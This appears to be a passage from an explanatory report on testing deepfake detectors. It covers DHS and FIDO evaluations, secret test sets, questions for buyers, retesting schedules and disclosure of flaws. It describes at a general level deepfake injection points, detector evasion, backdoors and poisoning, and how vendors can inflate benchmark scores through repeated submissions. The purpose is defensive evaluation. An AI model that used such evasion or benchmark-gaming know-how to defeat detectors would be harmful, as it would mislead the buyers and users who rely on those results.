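*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that DHS is extending its tests to cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Results from the previous round show why buyers should look beyond the best figure. The systems that compare a selfie with an identity document rejected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts, but the median anti-spoofing system caught only 53% of attempts with the most effective spoof. About one in four legitimate users also failed to complete the process.

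Certification by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, requires tests by an approved laboratory. Version 5.0 of its face-verification requirements calls for more test subjects at one level and sets stricter limits on false acceptances and rejections. Testing with spoofs shown to a camera doesn't cover *injection*, where the attacker feeds a deepfake directly into the system. According to Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium, this can happen in the camera feed, inside the app, or between the app and the remote server. He said vendors disagree about which of these they are responsible for, so a buyer should get a vendor's responsibilities in writing.

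The British scheme is still at an early stage. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published in February 2026, says the results will set standards for industry once the evaluation is complete. The government also funded a challenge in which more than 350 people worked on time-limited cases, which may resemble police work more closely than a benchmark does.

WITNESS's checklist has the broadest scope, but security accounts for little of the score. A developer gets three points for each "yes", out of a possible 177. Testing against evasion is worth three points, and so is letting outsiders attack the tool. A detector with a backdoor could get nearly full marks, because the checklist doesn't cover whether anyone has looked for poisoning or where the detector's software packages came from. It covers secure handling of sensitive data, but not whether the detector's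 scores reveal who was in its training data.

These gaps have practical causes. In NIST's pilot, for example, teams submit only their systems' outputs. Evaluators can't use those outputs to test for membership leakage unless they know who was in the training data, or to find an unknown trigger unless a test image contains it. These tests need the developer's cooperation, which a certification scheme could require but a public competition probably can't.

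### Should the test set be secret?

Developers who have the test files can train on them or tune the detector to them, and forgers can practice on them. DHS therefore keeps its document images private and gives vendors no samples. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest that gave its 337 participants 24 hours to run their detectors on unfamiliar, unlabeled files. Testers who collect their own secret set also avoid the risk that someone has poisoned both the training and test files of a downloaded dataset.

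*SPRINT* (2025) keeps secret part of a system that identifies which generator made an image, because attackers can adapt to public systems. Yao and Juarez warn that if a system resists an attacker who doesn't know how it works, this may only mean that the attacks tried so far don't transfer to it. A leak or a close imitation of the system could change the result.

The main objection to secret test sets is that outsiders can't check them. The labels may be wrong, some groups of people may be missing, or the fakes may be as poor as the face swaps that Schuckers found in existing datasets. Buyers also can't tell whether the test files resemble their own. The set may not stay secret either, because if a vendor runs the detector on its own servers, the testers have to send it every file.

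Repeated attempts make a secret test less reliable, even if none of its files leak. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a test with 1,000 files. Chance typically moves each score by about one percentage point. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best score would be close to 92% on average, and the vendor could advertise that score without having improved the detector.

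A sensible compromise is for testers to keep the current files secret but publish how they collected them, how many there are of each kind, and a few examples. An independent reviewer can check the labels. The testers can limit each vendor to one or two attempts per round, then publish the old files when they introduce a new set. DHS plans to hold about two rounds a year, which would suit this approach.

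### What a buyer should ask

A buyer could begin with these questions:

- Which version did you test, including the weights, face extractor and packages, and is it the version we will get?
- At our threshold, how many fakes does it miss and how many genuine videos does it flag? How many separate videos did you test?
- Which deepfake methods in the test were absent from the training data?
- How much access did the people who tried to evade it have, and how long did they spend?
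- Where did the training data come from, and what did the membership-inference test find?
- How did you look for backdoors, and has that search ever found one you planted yourselves?
- Who tested the upload service, and which serious flaws are still open?
- What does the detector return when it can't analyse a file?

No single organisation can do all the testing. The developer has the training data and weights, so it has to run the membership and backdoor tests or give an outside specialist access. An independent laboratory should repeat the accuracy and evasion tests, since the developer has an interest in good results. The break-in test needs security specialists who didn't build the service.

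The buyer should also try the detector on its own material. A small newsroom could send 50 genuine clips and 50 known fakes through the apps its sources use, then run the detector on the results. Even if the detector made no mistakes, the test would only put each error rate below about 6%, but it could quickly expose a detector that fails on compressed video.

A detector trial should include the people who will act on the results. Help Net Security describes a 2024 fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.5 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of several colleagues. The company discovered the fraud weeks later while reconciling its accounts. An attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive failed because the target asked a personal question. A detector played no part in either case. A company that buys a detector to prevent fraud should test whether its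 staff still call the person back on a known number when the detector labels a video real.

### When to test again

NIST's forensic guidelines call for periodic tests against new fakes and a *regression test* after every software update. A regression test compares the old and new versions' results on the same files. It can be automated, but some changes require further testing.

| What has changed | What to repeat |
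|---|---|
| Training data or weights | Every test of the detector's verdicts, plus the membership test and backdoor search |
| Face extractor or video decoder | Regression, compression and evasion tests, and the security test of uploads |
| Another dependency | Regression test, package checks and a security test of anything that uses it |
| Threshold | Error rates, recalculated from saved scores, and the evasion test |
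| A new deepfake method is in circulation | Accuracy on fakes made with that method |

If the testers keep using the same files, developers will gradually learn to do well on them. The regression set can stay the same, because its purpose is to reveal changes, but the accuracy test needs new videos each time. anlen and Wojciak add that developers should withdraw a public detector when they stop maintaining it, since people may still trust its results.

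### Reporting results without helping attackers

A useful test report gives the error rates for each kind of media, the number of independent trials and the access that each attacker had. It can leave out working triggers, the altered files that the detector missed, and the exact settings of a successful attack. Testers can give those to the developer straight away, and to buyers or auditors who agree to keep them confidential. They should normally wait for a fix before publishing details of a flaw in the service.

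anlen and Wojciak recommend describing a detector's purpose and training only in general terms. But a report can also be too vague to check, and a claim that a detector is "robust against attacks" is worthless without the rates behind it. Yao and Juarez published their code, which lets other researchers repeat the attacks and improve their defences, and also saves an attacker some work.

Testers should tell users which kinds of fake a detector misses, even if they keep the individual test files secret. This is the hardest disclosure decision, because forgers may start using a method if they read that the detector misses nearly half the fakes made with it. But a forger can discover the same weakness with a few hundred queries, while an ordinary user who doesn't know about it may accept a fake as genuine.
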